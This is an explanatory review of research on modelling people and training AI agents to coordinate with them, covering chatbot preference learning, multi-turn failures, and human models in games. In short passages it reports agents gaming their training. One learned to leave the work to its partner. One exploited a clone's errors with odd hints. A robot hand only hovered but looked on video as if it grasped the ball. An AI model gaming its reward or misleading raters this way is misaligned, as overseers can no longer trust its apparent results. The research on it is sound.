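Developers train chatbots using people's judgements about which of two replies is better. They fit a score *r* to these judgements, modelling the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as *e*<sup>r(A)</sup>/(*e*<sup>r(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>r(B)</sup>), then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the two conversations in each comparison differ only in the last message. They argue that training for highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions, because their benefit comes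 later.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to shorten a contract. There is a 60% chance that she wants a summary and a 40% chance that she wants some clauses removed. The right result earns 10 points, and each extra exchange subtracts 1. A chatbot that asks which she wants earns 9. A chatbot that guesses she wants a summary has a 60% chance of earning 10. If it guesses wrong, it earns 9 if it recovers and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing therefore earns 9.6 on average if the chatbot always recovers, which is better than asking, but only 7.8 if it recovers half the time. A rater who compares a finished summary with a question doesn't see what happens after either one, so the summary looks more helpful.

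So the value of asking depends on how well chatbots recover from a wrong guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots recover badly. The researchers split 600 tasks into pieces and had a language model play a user who reveals at most one piece per message. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour. A chatbot that answers at this point will say three hours. If the user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the right answer becomes five hours.

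Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six types of task and found that performance averaged 39% lower when the task was spread over several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models given all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so dividing the task into pieces was not the cause. Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's good runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled. Models answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the earlier pieces in each message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 over several messages, 65 with the repetition, and 93 with everything in one message.

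Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed. Few people give one fact at a time, as the simulated user did, but in a smaller test with two models, splitting the task into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

Newer models still have this problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused 414 of these tasks with eight models and scored only the final reply. The average score fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several. The table gives the percentages for three of the models.

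| Model | Maths | Code | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

Two of the three models now have almost no trouble with code. The database scores are somewhat suspect, because the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 38, close to the three models in the table. Something in the set-up may be limiting all four models.

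Average scores fell by another 8 points when the user suggested a change and then withdrew it. In one such conversation, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the question is how much more Jairus earns than Jenny for 20 tasks. The user proposed raising Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested models with simulated users who revealed details, revised them and switched tasks, making six such changes per conversation. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99% to 80.5% on school maths. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, its score fell only from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 86% to 84%. The software test used 50 tasks, so these drops amount to three tasks and one task. Three other models fell to zero on the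 software tasks, at least some of them because they ran out of tool calls.

Two further tests compare opening requests with later ones. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 to 59.0 after the opening question. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. These drops are weaker evidence that models lose track of a conversation, because the later questions are different and may simply be harder, and because *ToolTurns* warns that its scoring can miss information that a model reused from earlier in the conversation.

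None of these experiments shows that preference labels cause the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a failure to understand what the user means, not to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) argues that training that rewards the immediate reply makes premature answers more likely. Its remedy starts with a different kind of labelled data, conversations in which the correct response to an incomplete request is to wait or ask. Small models trained on these conversations learned to hold back, but held back too much until they had further training. Labelled data can evidently teach a chatbot to ask questions if it includes examples in which asking is labelled as the correct response.

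### Labels that record a mistaken belief

Preferences are harder to use when the person giving them is also part of the team. To ask about teamwork, the agent has to show her two possible episodes, which include predictions of her own actions. If those predictions are poor, she is judging teamwork that would not happen. Bhambri and colleagues tested several standard algorithms on simulated tasks, with computed policies in place of the person. Preference learning worked well only when the person had a single plan in mind and the agent already had access to it.

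A preference can also come from a wrong idea of how the task works. A cook might believe that soup burns if nobody watches it, when in this kitchen it can't burn. Shown two recordings, she prefers the one in which the agent stands by the pot. If the learning algorithm is designed on the assumption that she understands the kitchen, it will infer that she values standing by the pot and will train an agent to stand there.

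*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 211 people. Participants first learned how movement worked in a simple grid world, then read instructions that changed their understanding of it. Their feedback changed as a result. This happened whether they chose between two routes, corrected a route or decided when to switch the agent off, so asking for a different type of feedback does not avoid the problem. The trial shows that false beliefs get into the labels, but because it used a simple navigation task, it gives little idea of how often this happens when people rate chatbots.

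### The case for keeping the labels

A defender of labelled data can reply that these objections mostly apply to making the label the agent's target. The same data can instead be used to build a human model, which predicts what the person will do. The agent then trains with that model as its partner and learns from the results of its own actions, including in states that no recorded player reached. This can take as little data as the 18 Minecraft games. Laidlaw and colleagues' clone, combined with a planning algorithm, finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to the human subjects' 80%, and still predicted people's actions well.

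Using a human model doesn't fill the gaps in the data. If nobody recorded how people react to a blocked doorway, the model's prediction of their reaction is a guess, and the agent may learn to rely on it. Some gaps are easy to fill while the data is being collected, though. A hospital that is labelling scans can also record the radiologist's answers before and after she sees the AI's suggestion. Kong and colleagues need only those answers, the AI's own answers and the correct ones to estimate overlap and trust. Someone collecting preferences can ask the raters what they think will happen next in each recording, which would have revealed the cook's belief about burning soup.

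## Building a model of the person

Designers can build a human model from an assumption about what people are trying to achieve, from recordings of what people did, or from a mixture of the two. A model based on an assumption takes little effort to build and can be used in settings where nobody has been recorded, such as a new kitchen, but people may not behave as it predicts. Recordings allow better predictions of how the recorded people will behave, but provide little information about situations those people never faced.

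### Assuming the person is nearly rational

A common assumption is that people usually choose good actions and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of action *a* in state *s*, meaning the total reward the person can expect after taking it. The *noisily rational* model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, makes the chance of an action proportional to *e*<sup>βQ</sup>:

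$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The number β, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose fetching an onion is worth 10 points and fetching a plate 8. The model gives the onion a probability of 88% at β = 1, 55% at β = 0.1 and 50% at β = 0. Only the two-point difference matters, so values of 110 and 108 would give the same predictions.

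To use this model, a designer needs the person's reward and a way to compute values, but hardly any recordings, because a few observed choices are enough for a rough estimate of β. For example, someone who picks the onion 73% of the time has a β of about 0.5, and the designer can use that estimate in a kitchen with a different layout.

The noisily rational model's main fault is that it treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken route A four days in a row. The model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because its prediction depends only on the current state and the values of the actions. Lowering β after each surprise doesn't help much. It makes the predictions less certain, but for any β of zero or more,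 the formula never gives route A a higher probability than route B.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary from state to state, so the model can predict more mistakes in some states than in others. This has the same limit unless β can be negative. A designer could also conclude that the person likes route A and change the model's reward for her to match. That would fix the prediction, but if she takes route A only out of habit, an agent using the new reward would help her take the longer route.

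Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the formula to whole policies instead of single choices. Their *Boltzmann policy distribution* starts by giving each policy π a probability that grows with its expected return *J*(π):

$$P(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

The model then updates these probabilities as it observes the person. Suppose there are only two routes, A worth 8 and B worth 10, and only two possible policies, one that takes A 90% of the time and one that takes B 90% of the time. If β is 1 and only one day's reward counts, the policy that favours A is worth 8.2 and the one that favours B is worth 9.8, so the model initially assigns an 83% probability to the policy that favours B. It therefore predicts a 23% chance that the person takes A on the first day. If she does, the chance that she takes A on the second day rises to 62%. After four days of A, the chance for the fifth day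 is 90%.

Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that receives a random vector along with the state, so that each vector produces a different policy. They reward the network for producing policies that score well and differ from one another. They then generate thousands of games with these policies and train a second network to predict the next action from the previous actions. This requires no human data if the reward is known, but the designer has to set how consistent the policies are.

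Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on recordings of real people in three Overcooked layouts. The noisily rational model did no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as a behaviour-cloned model, although it could learn about the player only from the current game, which lasted under three minutes. An agent trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution also scored higher than one trained with the noisily rational model, but the partner in that test was a behaviour-cloned model, not a person. Surprisingly, agents that could remember the partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that couldn't. They suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train.

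The method still assumes that people act fairly close to optimally. It can learn that someone always takes the second-best route, but it will be slow to recognise a player who has misunderstood the game.

### Copying people, with some planning added

Behaviour cloning makes no assumption about what people want. Its weakness as a human model is different from its weaknesses as an agent. It copies the results of planning without doing any planning. This is clear in chess, where data is plentiful. The Maia models are clones, each trained on roughly 10 million online games by players of similar strength. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) reports that the strongest Maia model it used, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, appears to play clearly below that level except in very fast games, when people have little time to plan. The weakest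 seems able to outplay the people it copies, because averaging over many players removes their individual mistakes.

Jacob and colleagues add the planning back. Their method, piKL, searches for good actions but stays close to a cloned policy. ("KL" stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) In its simplest form, it chooses actions with probability

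$$P(a\mid s)\propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)\;e^{\,Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where the search estimates *Q* by trying out sequences of moves in a simulator. Suppose a clone gives the onion, worth 10, only 30% and the plate, worth 8, the other 70%. At λ = 1 the hybrid gives the onion 76%, and at λ = 10 it gives 34%, close to the clone. An action that people never take stays at zero however good it is. If the clone gave every action the same probability, the formula would reduce to the noisily rational model with β = 1/λ.

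Adding search made the predictions slightly more accurate and the play much stronger. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. For chess players rated around 1100, the gain was only 0.2 points, which fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead. With some of the search settings that improved prediction, the model also beat the clone without search in more than 90% of games.

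Varying λ gives a range of skill levels. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this in Hanabi in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. Their network trained to imitate human players scored 19.7 points when paired with a copy of itself. They generated games using search at several values of λ, then trained a new network to imitate those games, with λ as an input. Paired with a copy of itself, the new network scored 21.8 at the most cautious setting and 22.7 at the least cautious. An agent can then practise with partners of different strengths that all follow roughly human conventions.

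PiKL needs recordings, a simulator and the person's reward. It may also underestimate how often people make the mistakes they make consistently, because the search moves probability away from these mistakes even though the clone has copied them.

### Eight models of the same builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared these approaches in the Minecraft building task. They trained two models by reinforcement learning alone, with the house plan as the goal. One used PPO, a standard algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes it approximate the noisily rational model. The other used AlphaZero, which combines learning with search. They also trained three clones, one on the solo games, one on the assisted games and one on all 18, and built a piKL hybrid from each. The table gives the average −log *p* penalty for each model's predictions of what real people did when playing alone, and how much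 of a house each model finished by itself in 20 minutes.

| Human model | Prediction penalty (lower is better) | House finished |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 58% |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 71% |
| Hybrid, solo games | 2.18 | 82% |
| Hybrid, assisted games | 2.25 | 92% |
| Hybrid, all games | 1.98 | 91% |
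| Real people | – | 95% |

A penalty of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15%, which is good with around 20,000 possible actions. The PPO model's penalty of 12.23 corresponds to a probability of about one in 200,000. Spreading the probability evenly over all the actions would have given a lower penalty of 9.9, so the PPO model was confidently wrong. It had the exact goal but no information about the order in which people place blocks, how often they pause, or where they stand.

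The best clone predicts slightly better than the best hybrid but builds much more slowly than people do. The hybrid's pace is close to theirs, but this is partly because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned it to be, so it is not independent evidence that the hybrid builds for the same reasons people do. Keeping the hybrid closer to the clone lowered the penalty from 1.98 to 1.91, but after ten minutes that version had finished only 65% of a house, 10 points less than the version they chose. A looser setting had finished 82% by then, slightly more than people, but its penalty was 2.28. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the hybrid trained on all the games as the partner for their assistant.

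With only 18 games to learn from, the details of training mattered. Removing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the best clone's penalty from 1.89 to 2.56. Removing the extra training examples made by altering the recordings raised it to 2.41, and removing the player's previous action from the inputs raised it to 2.40. Each of these changes raised the penalty more than training on only half the games did.

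### Too little data, or the wrong data

A model of a person can be useless without its prediction penalty showing it. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) found this in *Optimal Behavior Prior* when they tried to clone a simulated cook that could work in any of about 10<sup>13</sup> Overcooked kitchens. The cook's settings were fitted to human data or chosen to look human. They recorded one game in each of 40 kitchens and trained on half of the games. An ordinary clone, which starts from random weights, then served no soup in five new kitchens.

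The remedy was to train an agent by self-play in many kitchens and use its weights as the starting point for the clone. People are not optimal, but they are much closer to optimal than to random, so the network no longer has to learn from the recordings what a pot is for. This clone served soup in the new kitchens and scored much closer to the simulated cook than the earlier clone did, although the two had almost the same prediction penalty.

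The simulated cook, like real players, stood still on more than half of its moves. A uniform guess over the six actions gets a penalty of 1.79. Always giving "wait" a probability of 55% and splitting the rest evenly among the other five actions lowers the penalty to about 1.41. A clone can therefore lower its penalty a lot by learning that people wait, without learning anything about cooking. Yang and colleagues found that the ordinary clone had reached its low penalty mostly this way.

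Before this extra training, the self-play agent was a bad human model because it never waited. The Minecraft comparison later showed the same problem with real people, as the two models trained by reinforcement learning were the worst at predicting their actions. An agent that plays well can be a useful starting point for a human model, but it can't replace one. Yang and colleagues tested their method only with simulated cooks, so it is less certain how useful it would be with scarce recordings of real people.

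More data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong situations. Swamy and colleagues showed this in 2019 with their simulated driving task. The robot's car is ahead of a human driver on a three-lane road, and two trucks block the centre and right lanes. The robot's best plan is to move into the left lane in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. Swamy and colleagues first trained both their human models on recordings of the driver alone on the road.

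The structured model, which assumes that the driver wants to keep clear of other cars, predicted that she would make room even without recordings of the two cars interacting, and the robot merged in front. The black-box network's training data had no examples of a driver reacting to anything, so it predicted no reaction, and the robot waited for her to pass. Adding recordings in which the robot drove past at constant speed didn't change this. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't either, because it never cut in and so never recorded a driver making room. The network matched the structured model only when the researchers gave it examples from a robot that already had the best plan, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

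The simulated driver behaved exactly as the structured model assumed and could read the robot's plan, so this was close to a best case for that model. Swamy and colleagues then broke the assumptions in eight ways, for example by giving the driver blind spots, making her panic, or making her want to stay in front of the robot. The structured model still did at least as well, but partly by luck. It wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot's planner, which looked only five steps ahead, chose to merge. Merging happened to be the better choice over the whole drive. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box models would usually do better with enough data of the right kind.

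Structured models have done worse in later tests with real people. The noisily rational model did no better than guessing in Overcooked, and PPO did worse than guessing in Minecraft, although both had the right goal. The 2019 result is still good evidence for the narrower claim that a model which includes a reason for people's reactions can predict a reaction nobody has recorded. A designer who has only a learned predictor can get some of this benefit by having the robot, or a person playing its part, try the unusual manoeuvre during data collection.

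### What the person believes

The models so far do not separately represent what the person knows. Suppose the soup is ready, and someone walks to the cupboard where the plates used to be. The cupboard is empty because the agent moved the plates to the drying rack while she was out of the room. The glasses are on a shelf beside the cupboard.

Suppose the agent starts with an 80% chance that she wants plates and a 20% chance that she wants glasses. A model of goals alone assumes that she knows where things are. If she wanted plates, she would probably go to the rack, so the chance of her walking to the cupboard is only 10%, compared with 90% if she wanted glasses. When she walks to the cupboard, the chance that she wants plates falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so the agent brings her a glass.

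A model that includes beliefs works out the goal *g* and the belief *b* together from the action *a*:

$$P(g,b\mid a)\;\propto\;P(g)\,P(b)\,P(a\mid g,b)$$

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't know about the move.

| Goal | Where she thinks the plates are | Probability before | Chance she walks to the cupboard | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | Cupboard | 0.40 | 0.9 | 62% |
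| Plates | Rack | 0.40 | 0.1 | 7% |
| Glasses | Either | 0.20 | 0.9 | 31% |

Now the most likely explanation is that she wants plates and is mistaken about where they are, so the agent brings plates from the rack.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the noisily rational model to a series of actions. It uses the same formula for the probability of each action, but computes the values from what the person believes about the world, and updates those beliefs as she sees more. The designer has to choose which beliefs and goals to include. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this choice by proposing a set and adjusting it.

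In this calculation, a habit can look like a false belief. Someone who always checks the cupboard before the rack, wherever she thinks the plates are, can seem to believe wrongly that they are in the cupboard. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) found a related problem in modelling how people guess an AI's goal from its behaviour. A model that accounted for how people actually behave matched their guesses better than one that assumed optimal behaviour.

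The result also depends on how likely a false belief was beforehand. If the agent had been 95% sure that she saw it move the plates, it would put the chance that she wanted plates at only 38%. So the agent needs to keep track of what she has seen. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a robot that does this for household objects. It keeps one map of where it thinks the objects are and another of where it thinks the person believes they are. Whenever it sees her, it estimates the path she has taken since the last sighting and which objects were in her view along the way, then copies their positions from its own map to hers.

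In the test, a simulated person came home to find most of the objects in the house moved, and walked through the rooms with the robot behind her. The robot estimated where she believed each object was, with an average error of about 0.36 metres. This is encouraging for the robot's cameras and maps, but less so for its ability to model real people, who forget and overlook things. The simulated person noticed everything in view and updated her beliefs by the same rule as the robot.

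A robot doesn't need to correct most of a person's false beliefs. *MindHelper* (2026) gives a robot the task of staying silent until a mistake stops the person from continuing her activity. In its example, David is wrong about where an apple is, and the robot waits until he fails to find it before fetching it from the refrigerator. Kolb and colleagues used a language model to choose which moved objects to mention for a given activity, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. With one prompt, 77% of the objects it mentioned were relevant, but it mentioned only 41% of the relevant ones. With another, the figures were 56% and 86%.

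Even a correct account of beliefs may not improve what an agent does. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) gave language models accurate information about who believed what in a collaborative task. A model with 27 billion parameters went from 22 successes in 40 to 30, but one with 4 billion went only from 5 to 8, because the information didn't help it plan. Claude, which already had 38 successes, fell to 37.

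Beliefs also affect how to interpret a person's feedback. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) define a *human belief model* for someone who judges an AI's behaviour. It lists the features of an episode that she cares about, how strongly each feature is really present, how strongly she believes it is present given what she saw, and which sets of values she could have. If feature *i* has value *R*<sub>i</sub>, true strength λ<sub>i</sub> and believed strength ε<sub>i</sub>, then

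$$\text{true value}=\sum_i \lambda_i R_i,\qquad \text{her rating}=\sum_i \varepsilon_i R_i$$

In one example, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but only hovered in front of it, which looked like a grasp on video. If a viewer rates the video 5 and the designer knows she believed the hand had grasped the ball, the designer can assign the 5 to grasping and 0 to hovering.

This doesn't always give a unique answer. If every video makes the rater believe that the hand both grasped and lifted the ball, a rating of 5 shows only that the two are worth 5 together. The designer can't tell what grasping alone is worth until the rater scores a video in which she sees only a grasp. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the true values if the real features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the features the rater believes she saw in the videos. They first assume that the designer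 knows the rater's beliefs exactly, then show that a less exact model can be enough. They propose building such a model from a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

### Choosing a model

If there are recordings of people doing the same task with a similar partner, the designer should start with a clone. The designer should check both how well it predicts people who are not in the training data and how well it does the task alone, since Yang and colleagues' clone would have passed only the first check. If the clone plays much worse than people do, and there is a simulator and a known reward, adding search will probably help. If many of the recorded actions are "wait", the penalty on the other actions is worth measuring separately.

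When the reward is known but there are no recordings, the Boltzmann policy distribution is better supported by evidence than the noisily rational model, though that evidence comes from only three small kitchens. The noisily rational model may still be good enough for short tasks that leave little room for habits, such as reaching for one of several objects. When the layout is new and there are only a few recordings, starting the clone from a self-play agent takes little effort to try.

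A model of beliefs is worth the extra work when people can be wrong about something that matters to the task and the agent can observe what they have seen. People will often have false beliefs about where things are in a house where things move while they are out, but rarely in a kitchen where both cooks can see everything, as in the original Overcooked. An agent that models only goals will misread what people do because of these false beliefs. For example, if someone looks for plates in a cupboard that now holds glasses, the agent will keep bringing glasses.

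## Training the agent against a model learned from people

Once a designer has a human model, the agent can train with it as a partner. The model becomes part of the environment. At each step it supplies the person's action, and the agent observes the result. Only the agent is learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response to the model. The trained agent will coordinate well with a real person only to the extent that the model acts as that person would.

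### The procedure

Carroll and colleagues set out the basic procedure for Overcooked in 2019:

1. Record people playing together. Pairs of online workers played through a web page. After dropping games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, the researchers had 12 to 17 games for each of five layouts, each about 1,200 timesteps long.
2. Split the recordings at random into two sets and fit a human model to each. Carroll and colleagues used behaviour cloning. Because they had so little data, they gave the clones 64 hand-picked facts about the kitchen, such as where the nearest onion was, instead of the full state.
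3. Make one clone the agent's partner in the simulated kitchen, and keep the other for testing.
4. Train the agent by self-play at first, so that it learns to cook.
5. Gradually replace the self-play games with games alongside the clone, until the agent plays only with the clone.
6. Test the agent with the second clone, and then with people.

If ε is the current share of self-play games, training in steps 4 and 5 adjusts the agent's policy π<sub>A</sub> to increase

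$$\varepsilon\,J(\pi_A,\pi_A)+(1-\varepsilon)\,J(\hat\pi_H,\pi_A)$$

where π̂<sub>H</sub> is the clone. In Cramped Room, ε stayed at 1 for the first 500,000 timesteps and then fell steadily, reaching 0 at 3 million.

Training begins with self-play because an agent that starts out with a competent clone may never learn to cook. The clone can serve soup by itself, and an untrained agent that moves about will often block it, so the agent can get more reward by standing aside than by trying to help. Carroll and colleagues found that in most layouts, agents trained with the clone from the start left all the work to it. They skipped self-play in the Forced Coordination layout because neither cook can serve a soup alone there.

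The second clone is a human proxy. Testing with it can reveal that an agent has only learned the first clone's quirks, but not faults that both clones share. They probably share some, because both learned by the same method from the same group of players, so an agent is likely to do better with the proxy than with people.

### Results in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues compared the agent trained with a clone to several alternatives. One was an ordinary self-play agent. Another came from population-based training, in which they kept three agents, trained them in every pairing, and regularly replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best. They also tested the clone itself as the agent, along with planners, which compute a plan during the game instead of learning a policy beforehand.

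When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population-based agents struggled to match even the clone, although they had done very well with their training partners. The agent trained with the clone did better than both. To see how much of the remaining shortfall came from errors in the clone, Carroll and colleagues also trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the proxy. This agent scored higher still, so a more accurate human model would have helped.

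They then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one of three agents. The agent trained with the clone scored higher overall than the self-play agent (*p* = .01) and the population-based agent (*p* < .01). It scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some layouts, people scored significantly higher with it than pairs of people did.

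The advantage over self-play is less certain than that *p*-value suggests. Before the analysis, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games because the recording was broken or the person seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. When the uncooperative games were included, the difference from self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = .06), but the difference from population-based training remained significant. There was a case for excluding the uncooperative games, since the experiment was about cooperation, but people will also test robots in real kitchens.

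The agents' behaviour suggests some reasons for the gains. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. The agent trained with the clone used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent usually acted as if traffic would go one way during any given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the clone also stuck to the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

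### Where the human model failed

The planners' results show that small errors in the model can greatly reduce performance. One planner worked out the best plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. It did badly with the proxy, largely because it planned as if its partner would move as efficiently as possible. A second planner, which had an exact model of the proxy, did much better. But when it used the other clone to predict the proxy, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and served little or no soup.

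To keep the planning manageable, Carroll and colleagues made every model deterministic, so it always took its most probable action. Suppose the planner waits because it predicts that its partner will step aside, but the partner also waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so the planner makes the same wrong prediction and waits again. The loops therefore result partly from removing the randomness, which makes them weaker evidence about learned models in general. The agent trained by reinforcement learning, whose clone still acted with some randomness, coped with the same kind of error.

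The clone predicted people poorly in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is why the agent did less well there. They blame the reinforcement learning for the agent's weaker results in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, because the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner.

Unlike people, the clone also never changed its habits in response to the agent. After picking up a soup in Cramped Room, the self-play agent always tried to go right and then down, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned this and kept clear. Carroll and colleagues think such adaptation helps explain why their agent's lead over the self-play agent was smaller with people than with the proxy. Because the clone never adapted, their agent also had no chance to learn that a person might adapt to it.

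One suggestion is to record people playing with the finished agent, retrain the human model on those games, and repeat the process, so that the model learns how people react to that agent.

### Human behaviour or just noise?

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for their result. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it leads its partner into a wider range of states. The agent may have improved because it practised in more situations, not because the clone resembled a person.

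They think this is unlikely and offer two pieces of evidence. Population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet it did no better than self-play. This is weak evidence, because a population of three agents that train together may not be very varied. The planners are better evidence. A planner computes what to do in any state it reaches, so gaps in training can't explain its failures. The planner given a model of an efficient partner still did badly, while the one given an exact model of the proxy did well. Correct predictions therefore helped for reasons other than robustness, at least in the two layouts small enough for planning.

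Later work gives the rival explanation more support. Gessler and colleagues trained self-play agents from the varied starting states described earlier, without any human data. The table gives these agents' average scores with partners from other training runs in the original Overcooked.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Varied starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
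| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

Practice in more states recovered much of the lost performance, although these partners were other agents and not people.

Carroll and colleagues also proposed training one self-play agent to work in any kitchen, to see whether the variety made it a better partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did almost exactly this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* and tested the agent with 80 people. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with varied artificial partners and had already beaten the 2019 method. The highest scores in the study went to E3T, which uses no human data. E3T trains an agent by self-play, adds randomness to the partner's actions, and teaches the agent to predict those actions.

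This doesn't settle the matter, because Jha and colleagues did not include an agent trained with a clone. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) didn't either. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, they varied both partners and kitchens but used cloned humans only for testing. A direct test would train one agent with a clone and another with an equally noisy partner that does not behave like a person, then test both agents with people. If the two did equally well, a designer of a kitchen like these could skip recording people.

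### Keeping the agent close to human play

When conventions matter more, as in Hanabi, a noisy partner is less likely to be enough, because random hints don't teach an agent what people mean by their hints. But an agent that trains with a clone of human players can learn to rely on the clone's arbitrary responses to hints the clone has never seen. For example, the agent can learn to give a bizarre hint that happens to make the clone play the right card but will confuse a person.

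In 2022, Hu and colleagues suspected that one of their agents was exploiting errors in their clone, which had learned from about 235,000 online games. The agent was trained as a plain best response to the clone and scored 23.2 points with it, about as high as their more human-like agent scored with much stronger partners.

They changed the procedure in three places. They replaced the clone with the range of stronger human models described earlier, which they had made with piKL. They also had the agent search ahead during play to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions. And during training, they had the agent choose the action with the highest value of

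$$Q(s,a)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)$$

where *Q* is the expected future score and λ was 0.1. Suppose one hint is worth 20.0 points and people would give it 60% of the time, while an odd hint is worth 20.3 and people would give it one time in a thousand. The formula gives 19.95 for the usual hint and 19.61 for the odd one, so the agent gives the usual hint. If the odd hint were worth 21 points, the agent would give it. The extra term therefore settles close decisions in favour of what people do, but still allows a large improvement.

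In the first trial, 56 people of varying skill each played with an expert human, the plain best response and the new agent, without knowing which was which. They averaged 14.5 points with the experts, 16.7 with the plain agent and 17.2 with the new one. Standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, too large to tell which agent was better. But even the plain agent did at least as well as the experts, who had more than 500 hours of practice. Experts did better with each other, averaging 23.1 points, compared with 19.3 when they played with the new agent.

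Hu and colleagues then had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games. With the new agent, the experts averaged 22.2 points and reached a perfect score in 32% of games, compared with 21.2 points and 23% with the plain agent. Both differences favour the new agent, but neither is conclusive (*p* = .097 for average points and .058 for perfect scores). The researchers lacked the resources to test the three changes separately, so it is also unclear which of them helped.

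### Human-regularised learning in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They move at the same time, and a player can rarely get far without another's support. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. The game tests whether an agent can work with people when that suits both sides, though it isn't a common-payoff game, because only one player can win outright.

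In the game Diplomacy, self-play without human data worked well with two players but badly with seven. The agent DORA, from *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), was superhuman in the two-player game. In the seven-player game, a single DORA among six agents built from human data did no better than average, while a single agent built from human data lost heavily among six DORAs. Each agent's play was reasonable among its own kind, as one would expect if the two groups had different conventions.

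*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* describes a successor, Diplodocus, that keeps self-play but holds it close to human play. On each turn, a search looks for moves that do well against what the others are likely to do. Each simulated player *i* maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

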